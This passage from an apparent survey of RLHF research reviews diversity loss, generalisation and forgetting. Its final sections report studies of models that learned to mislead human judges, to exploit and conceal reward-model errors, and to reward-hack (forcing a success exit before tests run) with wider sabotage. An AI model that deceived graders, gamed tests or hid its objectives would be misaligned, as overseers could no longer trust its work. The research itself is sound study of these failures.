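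A more recent experiment did show the expected effect. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the individual first and another that favours the group. The training always favoured the same side. The models came to choose that side by default and got worse at taking the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to. For the same number of training steps, a weaker KL penalty made them even worse at following such prompts, both with RLHF on a Llama 3.1 model and with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini.

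Because there were only two possible answers, Dierking and colleagues could calculate the expected reward and the KL penalty exactly, instead of estimating them from sampled responses, as PPO does. Their training could therefore follow the objective much more closely, which may be why the penalty worked as it should in theory. But they measured the ability to follow instructions, not the variety of free text, so the two experiments don't directly conflict.

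Their results also suggest that a narrow default can come with a loss of ability. When a model failed to take the requested side, it usually also failed to recognise which answer belonged to that side. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged.

### Which stage removes the variety?

Kirk and colleagues compared PPO with the SFT model it started from, so they could not see what diversity SFT had already removed. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) began their comparison with the pretrained model. They used Olmo 3, a family of open seven-billion-parameter models with checkpoints available after every stage. None of the stages used PPO, and the reinforcement learning was a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.

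The family has three branches. The Think branch begins with SFT on 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning written by two other models. The Instruct branch continues from the Think SFT checkpoint with 2.2 million examples that come from a wider range of sources and leave out the step-by-step reasoning. Both branches then go through DPO and reinforcement learning. The third branch, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and used Sentence-BERT to measure how much the responses varied in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

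| Branch | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct branch started SFT from a checkpoint that had already lost 62% of its variety. Its loss after SFT was 38%, so that stage restored some variety, and the figure doesn't show what SFT on those examples would do to a pretrained model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the branches to the data, since two teachers give a model a narrower set of answers to imitate than many do. This is plausible, but the branches also differ in their starting points and in whether the examples include reasoning. DPO removed more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Instruct had more left to lose.

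To test whether reasoning before answering was itself responsible, researchers made the Think models skip it by starting each response with an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by more on harder problems. Diversity hardly changed, so the narrowing must be in the weights.

RL-Zero kept most of its variety partly because training changed its behaviour less. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for the finished Think model. The loss of variety on a single task can also be much larger than the average. Reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct branch's variety by only 5 points overall but by 37 on GSM8K, where the reward favours one dominant way of reaching a correct answer.

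Gwern's distinction between wording and content is clear in these models. On story prompts, the Think branch's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The pretrained model's low score for wording may be partly due to repetition, because Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although Olmo's developers recommend 1 for the pretrained model. Kirk and colleagues' PPO summaries, by contrast, became less varied in both wording and meaning.

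These results weaken the assumption that reinforcement learning is the main reason finished models give similar outputs, but PPO with a learned reward may still reduce variety. A correctness check gives every correct answer the same reward, while a learned reward model ranks answers even when they are equally good. The theory predicts that outputs will be much more concentrated in that case.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers?

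Some of the lost variety is no loss at all. A model that gets a sum wrong in ten different ways has varied outputs, and training should remove them. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured diversity once over all 16 responses, D_all, and once over the correct ones, D_correct. The share of the loss that is real narrowing is then

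$$\frac{D_{\text{correct}}^{\text{base}} - D_{\text{correct}}^{\text{trained}}}{D_{\text{all}}^{\text{base}} - D_{\text{all}}^{\text{trained}}}$$

Suppose training lowers diversity from 0.30 to 0.15 over all responses and from 0.20 to 0.12 over the correct ones. The drop of 0.08 among correct responses is real narrowing, and it accounts for 53% of the total drop of 0.15. The other 47% comes from removing errors.

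The share was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, between 57% and 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and below 10% on another, HumanEval. The HumanEval figure may be too low, because Sentence-BERT was made for ordinary language. On measures designed for code, the Think model's correct programs were quite similar in structure.

When a model's correct answers become less varied, sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one improves accuracy less. This common method, called majority voting, works best when the errors are scattered. On GSM8K, it raised the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. The Think model had only 7 points left to gain, so a fairer comparison is between models of similar accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning each solved about 49%. The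 RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measure diversity on open-ended tasks by counting only the responses that are good enough to use. They gave models 108 programming prompts that specify the input but not what the program should do. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns a result on every test input, and two programs are different if their outputs differ on any of those inputs. They define effective semantic diversity as the number of different valid programs divided by the number of samples.

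The effective diversity of a set of programs is the number of different behaviours among those that run, divided by the total number written. Suppose a pretrained model writes ten programs, of which three run, all behaving differently. Its score is 0.3. If a PPO model writes ten programs, of which nine run, with five different behaviours, its score is 0.5, although its working programs are more alike. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Preference training, including PPO, made the valid programs less varied but increased their number enough to raise effective diversity. Effective diversity also rose for short stories, where a language model judged both quality and similarity. Some of the PPO models came from Meta and the SFT models they were compared with came from another developer, so differences in training data could explain part of the gain.

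## Does the improvement hold on inputs unlike the training prompts?

Researchers usually test an RLHF model on prompts from the same source as its training prompts, but users may ask for something quite different. For example, a model trained on Reddit posts might have to summarise a news article, which is out of distribution. On such inputs, the reward model can become less accurate and the policy can write worse responses. The policy's loss of quality can be larger or smaller than an SFT model's, regardless of which model is better.

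### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is a model's score on familiar inputs minus its score on new ones. The scores are usually win rates, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to a reference response. Suppose two models have these win rates:

| Model | Familiar inputs | New inputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| SFT | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

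The PPO model performs better on both kinds of input, so it is still the one to choose for the new inputs. However, the gap between its performance on the two kinds is twice as large. This gap is more useful for studying what training did, because its size suggests that part of the improvement depended on something specific to the training prompts.

Equal gaps can also represent different losses, and which loss is larger depends on the measure. A fall in win rate from 90% to 80% and a fall from 50% to 40% are both gaps of ten points. The first model keeps 89% of its win rate and the second keeps 80%, but the first model's odds of winning fall by a factor of 2.25 and the second's by a factor of 1.5. When two models have very different scores, a small difference between their gaps therefore means little.

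### From Reddit posts to news articles

Kirk and colleagues trained their LLaMA 7B summarisers only on Reddit posts, then also tested them on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one. Best-of-16 had the highest win rate on both Reddit posts and news, followed by PPO and then SFT. All three did worse on news, by about the same amount.

The order was the same for the largest OPT models. In the OPT experiments, Kirk and colleagues split the Reddit data in three ways to create new inputs and used a LLaMA reward model as the judge.

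The reward model agreed with labelers on 75.8% of Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of news comparisons. Its real loss of accuracy may be smaller than four points, since people also agree with each other less often about news summaries. Kirk and colleagues argue that best-of-16 depends on both the SFT model and the reward model, so if both had become worse on news, best-of-16 should have had a larger gap between Reddit and news than SFT did, but the two gaps were equal. This is reasonable but rough evidence that the reward model did not get worse, because a small loss of accuracy might hardly change which of the sixteen summaries scores highest.

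The reward model's accuracy on news could not affect the PPO policy in this experiment, because PPO uses the reward model only during training and the training prompts were all Reddit posts. Best-of-16, by contrast, uses the reward model every time it picks a summary. To benefit from a reward model that scores news summaries accurately, PPO would have to train on news articles. This would require no new human summaries or comparisons, because the policy writes the summaries and the reward model scores them.

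Researchers who ran PPO on code generation also attribute some of the generalisation to the reward model, which applies patterns from its training comparisons to pairs it has not seen, and some to PPO itself. They found that the reward model's generalisation reaches the policy through a diverse set of PPO prompts.

### Instructions with several steps

For general instructions, Kirk and colleagues used models from AlpacaFarm, an open project that had applied SFT and PPO to LLaMA 7B. They tested the models on new instructions generated in the same way as the training instructions, and on two sets of instructions unlike those used in training. The first, AlpacaEval, combines instructions from various public datasets. In the second, Sequential Instructions, each request contains several steps, and later steps often build on earlier ones.

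PPO had the highest win rate on all three sets, ahead of best-of-16 and SFT. The three methods had similar gaps on AlpacaEval, but PPO's gap was much smaller than SFT's on Sequential Instructions. When GPT-4 compared the models' responses directly, PPO's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions, a slight advantage that does not appear in the gaps.

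Kirk and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract than in their discussion. In the abstract, they write that RLHF generalises better than SFT, especially as the inputs become less familiar. In the discussion, they call the results mixed, with a clear advantage for RLHF on the hardest instructions and similar or slightly worse generalisation on milder shifts. They also describe the change from Reddit to news as difficult, but PPO's generalisation gap there was no smaller than SFT's. The claim that RLHF's advantage grows with the size of the shift therefore rests mainly on one test set.

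Length could explain some of that result, since RLHF models typically write longer responses, which are more likely to cover every step of an instruction. The extra text is a real improvement if it completes those steps, but GPT-4 may also have rated longer responses higher even when the added text didn't make them better.

### The same shift with newer models

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) repeated the Reddit-to-news test with more training methods in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, and used GPT-5-nano to compare the models' summaries with human ones. PPO and GRPO used a learned reward model. For every trained model in the table, they used only Reddit data for training.

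| Model | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, pretrained | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Llama, SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| Llama, DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| Llama, GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| Llama, PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| Olmo, pretrained | 41.8% | 39.1% | 2.6 |
| Olmo, SFT | 43.1% | 39.0% | 4.1 |
| Olmo, GRPO | 51.1% | 42.8% | 8.3 |
| Olmo, PPO | 48.2% | 41.7% | 6.5 |

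A model can have the best gap in a table because it got worse at the task it was trained on. With Llama, the three preference methods have gaps from −15 to 32 points, but their win rates on news differ by less than two points, so almost all the difference between their gaps comes from the Reddit scores. DPO made the Llama model very good at Reddit summaries, whereas PPO lowered the model's win rate on them from 59.6% to 44.3%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute PPO's negative gap partly to this drop, which they blame on unstable training.

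The pretrained Llama model already had a gap of 29 points, so a gap after fine-tuning may not be a result of the fine-tuning. The size of the gap also depends on the difficulty of the articles, the quality of the human summaries and the pretraining data. With Olmo, PPO beat SFT on both kinds of text and had a slightly larger gap than SFT, as in the invented example above.

On news, PPO beat SFT by almost 24 points with Llama but by fewer than 3 with Olmo. The results therefore match those of Kirk and colleagues on absolute quality, but they don't give a consistent estimate of the improvement or show that PPO reliably has a smaller gap.

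A judge may also overlook problems in a new domain. Karouzos and colleagues trained models on answers from AskEngineers, a Reddit forum, and tested them on cooking questions from AskCulinary. The gaps between the two domains were close to zero. But some answers treated cooking as an engineering problem, for example by explaining vegetables under a roasting turkey as a way to stop fat from burning on the pan. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style, the win rate of a Llama model trained with DPO fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, and that of an SFT model fell by a similar amount.

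Their safety test was less informative because training barely improved safety, even on the kind of request used in training. They trained models to respond safely to requests about cybercrime and then tested them on requests about violence. After GRPO with a reward model trained on the cybercrime comparisons, Llama's responses were safe 43.9% of the time on cybercrime and 39.5% on violence, compared with 38.4% and 32.9% before any training.

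### Reward models on unfamiliar comparisons

DPO trains no separate reward model, but its policy contains an implicit reward. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared this implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons. They used three training datasets and three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and measured how often each reward scored the preferred response higher, in the dataset used for training and in five others.

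On familiar data, the explicit reward model and the implicit reward performed about equally, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the tests. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of the tests. The implicit reward lost a further 3% in accuracy on average, and 7% at most.

The shift could come from new prompts or from new kinds of response, so Lin, Seto and colleagues tested each separately. To change the prompts, they trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested on news summaries that the same labelers had judged. To change the responses, they kept one set of prompts fixed and replaced the responses with ones from two Llama 3 models, and GPT-4 labeled the new pairs. The explicit model was more accurate in both cases.

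The policy's responses change during PPO training, so a reward model that stays accurate on new kinds of response should remain useful for longer. Lin, Seto and colleagues tested a related case with iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new responses, a reward model labels them and DPO trains on the results. After two rounds, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

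*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tests and rejects the explanation that implicit reward models are less accurate than explicit ones on new data because writing a good response is harder than judging one. The explanation rests on the fact that DPO uses one network for both tasks, whereas an explicit reward model only has to judge. The paper accepts that the difference in difficulty may help to explain why policies trained with DPO and RLHF differ.

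### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Training can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task. Four papers from 2025 disagree about how well reinforcement learning avoids this and whether it generalises better than SFT. All four used rewards that a program can check, so they are only indirect evidence about RLHF.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They used either SFT or GRPO, and GRPO had a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. They then used six unrelated benchmarks, in areas such as general knowledge and coding, to measure what the model had forgotten. At similar accuracy on the new task, GRPO preserved the old abilities much better than SFT. On mathematics, even a small improvement from SFT came with a sharp drop on the other benchmarks.

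Their explanation is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the starting model. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the starting model gives A 40% of the time, B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Several policies would always be correct:

| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers removed, same odds of A to B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.69 nats |
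| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.92 nats |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 2.30 nats |

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training on a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest policy that is always correct, which here is the one in the first row. SFT trains the model to imitate examples, so if they all use B, the model moves to the last row. Both models would always be correct, but SFT would have changed more of the model's behaviour.

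To test the idea, the researchers used a small network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as an answer for an even image, and measured how well it still recognised clothing. The KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method, while changes in the weights explained at most 58%. When they chose SFT labels to give the correct policy closest to the original, SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from the solution it reaches, which SFT can also reach with the right examples.

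In the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation. Lambert gives the 96% figure in his textbook without mentioning that it comes from the digit experiment. He also describes forgetting as directly proportional to KL, although the fitted curve was quadratic.

The theorem doesn't extend easily to RLHF. A right-or-wrong reward stops rising once every answer is correct, but a learned reward can keep rising as the policy moves further away, as it did in Huang and colleagues' two failed summarisation runs. Even when rewards are equal, training may not find the closest policy, as GX-Chen and colleagues' runs with the answers 1 and 2 showed.

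### A card game with new rules

Two papers by overlapping teams argue that reinforcement learning mainly repairs damage from SFT. Both use a game in which the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24. With 5, 4, 10 and 7, for example, it can answer (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test.

In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained two models with SFT and then PPO. Accuracy under new rules peaked early in SFT, then fell while accuracy under the training rules kept improving.

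| Model | SFT at its peak | End of SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

By these figures, PPO recovered practically all of the accuracy Qwen had lost and three quarters of what Llama had lost, though the paper reports up to 85% for Llama. The percentages are consistent with a test of 234 questions. If that was its size, Qwen's recovery is six more correct answers, which could easily be chance. Llama's is fifteen, which is stronger evidence but still not much.

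The later *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* by Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) adds navigation and matrix tasks, and starts PPO from many SFT checkpoints. In the card game, PPO improved accuracy under the new rules only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, where the SFT model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the familiar problems. Outside that range, most attempts get the same reward, so PPO has little to learn from. The variance of a right-or-wrong reward is 0.24 at 40% accuracy and 0.16 at 80%, but only 0.02 at 98%. Even within that range, PPO rarely beat the best early SFT checkpoint.

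Jin, Luan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they applied SFT on a broader set of reasoning examples, then DAPO on mathematics. They averaged scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics, including tests of general knowledge and safety. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average fell from a peak of 55.3 to 51.1 during SFT, then recovered to 54.6 during DAPO. For a three-billion-parameter model, it fell from 46.4 to 42.0 and recovered only to 43.6.

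The comparison with the best SFT checkpoint somewhat favours SFT. The researchers chose that checkpoint by its out-of-distribution scores, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. A developer who doesn't know what the new inputs will be couldn't choose it this way, and couldn't use the loss on familiar examples either, because that loss keeps falling. Reinforcement learning after a long SFT stage may therefore be useful in practice even if an earlier checkpoint would have done as well.

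### Varied prompts for SFT

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traces SFT's failures to the training data. The experiments used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The instructions never change during ordinary SFT, so a model can learn to ignore them. A Sokoban model that has only seen the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" may keep using them when the prompt asks for the numbers 1 to 4.

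They checked this with a test in which the prompt asked for numbers but the program still accepted only the old words. The SFT models did almost as well on this test as on the original task, so the models could still solve the puzzles and had failed the new version because they didn't follow the instructions.

Lin, Sang and colleagues then varied the instructions during SFT by giving the four moves random names in each Sokoban example and changing the values of the face cards. This greatly improved accuracy on instructions the models had not seen, but did not help them solve harder puzzles. Adding worked reasoning to the examples helped with larger grids, extra boxes and a fifth card. With both changes, SFT matched or beat GRPO.

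The result depends partly on reinforcement learning, because the reasoning examples came from a Qwen model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on each task. Lin, Sang and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each problem and kept the correct ones. The result agrees with a further experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, in which a model trained by SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning forgot no more than the second model had. Varying the rules in training also makes the test more familiar, because a model trained with face cards worth 7, 8 and 9 has learned that their values can change, even if none of its training examples made them all worth 5.

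Data from the new domain also made a large difference in the summarization experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, where there was no single correct answer. Adding news examples to SFT raised Llama's win rate on news from 36.1% to 57.3% without any preference training, almost as high as PPO reached using only Reddit data. PPO's advantage on news is therefore more useful when developers don't know which inputs to expect, since otherwise they can get much of the improvement from SFT.

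### A bound for new prompts

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a limit on how much a policy trained on a finite set of prompts can lose on new ones. Let J be the average KL-penalised reward over all prompts, π* the best policy, and π_n the policy that is optimal for n training prompts. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

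$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_n) \lesssim \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Four times as many prompts therefore halve the bound. It holds under several strong assumptions:

- The true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), and the policy has the matching exponential form.
- Training uses the true reward, so there is no reward model to make mistakes.
- The training prompts cover the features well enough that the uncovered part of any response's features shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

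Also, training only approaches the policy π_n. For stochastic gradient ascent, which updates on one prompt at a time, the bound has an extra term of T^(−1/8) after T steps. Reducing that term to the size of the other one takes about n⁴ steps, or a trillion steps for 1,000 prompts. Huang and colleagues' PPO runs took about 8,000 steps. Training may converge much faster than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Li and colleagues confirmed the predicted rates in simulations with 24 and 32 features, not with language models.

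The bound covers unseen prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts, such as new Reddit posts for a model trained on Reddit posts. News articles could break the coverage assumption, because the quality of a news summary may depend on a feature that never varies among responses to Reddit posts. In that case, training on more Reddit posts would not teach the policy how to weigh that feature.

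## Which unintended behaviours appear in new situations?

A policy that writes good responses to new prompts can still have learned something its developers did not intend. Suppose labelers reward answers that are both correct and convincing. The policy could learn to give correct answers or just convincing ones, and as long as the same answers are both in training, the reward curve looks the same. To find out which it learned, researchers need a situation where the correct answer and the convincing one differ.

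The table shows what to expect from each of three possible results of training. A grader is anything that scores the output, such as a reward model, a person or a test program. An error is something the grader wrongly scores highly.

| What the policy learned | Error rewarded in training | New error, described in the prompt | No grader in sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of habits | Exploits it | Ignores it | Keeps the habits |
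| To produce whatever the grader rewards | Exploits it | Exploits it | Behaves normally |
| A general readiness to do harm | Exploits it | May exploit it | Still does harm |

A test on familiar errors can't distinguish these possibilities, and a real model may combine them. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several leading models reason explicitly about their grader without special prompting.

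### Alice and Bob

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a model whose answers show which of two learned rules it is using. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Half of the example answers began "I am Alice" and half "I am Bob". Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while Bob did the reverse. After supervised fine-tuning, the model used each name about half the time.

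Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, using only questions with label A. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A but fell from 40% to zero under label B, although the questions were the same. Training only on label B had the opposite effect. The pattern also appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

A simple model explains the result by treating the policy as a mixture of fixed rules whose weights training can adjust only through a softmax. The gradient for each rule is its weight times the difference between its average reward and that of the whole mixture, the same form as for single responses in Razin and colleagues' analysis. If three rules have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.8 and the gradients are +0.10, +0.06 and −0.16. Training suppresses the third rule and increases the first rule's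 lead over the second, although both earn full reward. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that both effects hold in general for such mixtures. So when two rules do equally well in training, training favours the one the model already follows more often, even if it behaves much worse elsewhere.

In this experiment, the reward selected Alice, and the prompts gave the model no reason to answer under label B. But the researchers had linked Alice to refusing under label B during SFT. The drop to zero therefore shows that training on one kind of prompt can ruin behaviour on another. It doesn't show how often ordinary training creates such a link.

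A second experiment replaced the labels with years. After SFT, the model mostly refused questions dated later than 2024. Reinforcement learning on questions from 2025 made it answer those, and further training on questions from 2026 made it answer those too, but its accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. Regular retraining on recent tasks would fix this kind of failure only after it had happened.

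### Judges with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence about PPO. It tests whether PPO makes answers more correct or only makes people more likely to accept them.

The question-answering experiments used passages of about 5,000 tokens, each with a question and two possible answers. A seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to choose an answer and argue for it. PPO trained the model with one of two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on human judgments of such arguments, and the general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' responses. For programming, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote solutions to competition problems and was rewarded if its solution passed the two easiest tests. This rule stood in for human judgment because people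 in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had written an answer. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers the judges accepted, counting only questions that both models got wrong.

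| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before and after PPO | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after PPO | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, the judges would have done better by tossing a coin.

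Before PPO, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After PPO, they were more consistent, and the evidence the model invented was more convincing. Its programs also became harder to read, so the judges relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the PPO model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The judges spent slightly longer on the PPO model's programs than on the earlier model's, so they had not become careless.

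As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for actual correctness. The answers became more correct, while approval and false positives rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found two serious problems in the question-answering experiment. The reward model received the question, the possible answers and the argument, but never the passage, so it could not check whether an answer was correct. The policy received only the beginning of the passage. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that about 88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information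 to answer the question.

A policy in this position can seldom work out the right answer but can still learn to argue well. The SFT model already chose answer B 88.5% of the time. When the critics ran the original code, the PPO models gave the same letter in about 98% of their answers.

They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both networks the full passage. This required a newer Llama model that could read longer texts. They also prompted the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the new model or the new prompts were enough to stop the decline.

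The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information. They said that people with little time can't check a long document either, and that many companies shorten their inputs to save computing power. They also stressed that they had never prompted or trained the model to deceive. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither restriction. They add that judges in the earlier research it drew on had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

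The critique greatly weakens the claim that this was a standard RLHF pipeline. But the critics did not repeat the study with human judges, so nobody has tested whether the corrected model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. A policy can become more accurate while also becoming more misleading. In the original experiment with the general reward model, about half the answers were wrong, and wrong answers that the judges accepted made up roughly 23% of all answers before PPO and 35% after it. If a model with 72% accuracy misled the judges as often when it was wrong as the model did after PPO, the figure would be 20%, which is lower than before PPO even though each mistake would be harder to catch.

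The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the experiment. The main weakness is that there were only ten judges. Nine made more errors after PPO, but the increase was only just statistically significant.

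### Chocolate in every recipe

Wen and colleagues' policy may have learned only habits that its reward favoured. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would exploit reward model errors that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting.

Researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on synthetic documents, such as news stories and paper abstracts, that presented these errors as real. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of the errors, and held out the other five. Exploiting a held-out error neither raised nor lowered the simulated reward,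 and the researchers removed SFT examples where a held-out error could have applied.

The test measured how often the model exploited an error, as a share of the responses where it could have done so. If 20 of 50 recipes contained chocolate, the rate would be 40%. Reading the documents hardly changed these rates, but they rose substantially during the later training, both for the 47 rewarded errors and for the five held-out ones.

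This shows that the model did not learn only 47 separate habits, but the documents had presented all 52 errors together, so rewarding most of them may have strengthened the whole group. To address this problem, a further test used a prompt containing several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered error, such as that reward models give higher scores to answers with blocks of computer code. When asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put its answer in an unnecessary code block. The model adopted preferences attributed to reward models more often than those attributed to other entities, which supports the idea that it had learned to produce whatever it believed reward models favour.

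The researchers engineered this behaviour, which did not come from an ordinary PPO run. They invented the errors, taught the model about them and rewarded it for exploiting nearly all of them. They also trained it to conceal what it had learned, to test whether other teams could uncover it. The study shows that a model can generalise from particular errors to the grader that makes them, but it does not estimate how often this happens without such deliberate training.

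*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) reports a similar result with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The replication used the same documents but replaced the later training with DPO on pairs of responses, one exploiting many errors and the other few. The model generalised to the held-out errors, while a version trained only with SFT on the high-scoring responses did not. This may be because DPO trains the model on the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring responses, whereas SFT uses only the high-scoring ones. This kind of generalisation therefore does not require reinforcement learning, but SFT alone may not be enough.

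### From cheating on tests to other harms

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) examines the effects of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program exit with a success code before its tests run. The researchers told a model about such tricks, through synthetic documents or its prompts, and then trained it on Anthropic's own coding tasks, where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and then also showed bad behaviour in unrelated tests, such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

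The reward came from programs that checked code, so the training was reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), not RLHF. The reward reinforced the cheating, but the researchers had also given the model knowledge of how to cheat and chosen tasks that allowed it. Two later studies help show how much each factor contributed.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and DAPO. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The worst documents-only run had an overall misalignment score of 12.8%, and most of this came from one test, on which the model misbehaved 65% of the time. In two of the four models, the documents had already increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, so comparing the models before and after the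 whole procedure would wrongly attribute that increase to the reward. The researchers therefore also trained models on the same tasks with the tricks disabled, and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model misbehaved significantly more than this baseline.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training a model on documents that discussed cheating, but contained no demonstrations of it, could make the model cheat either more or less.

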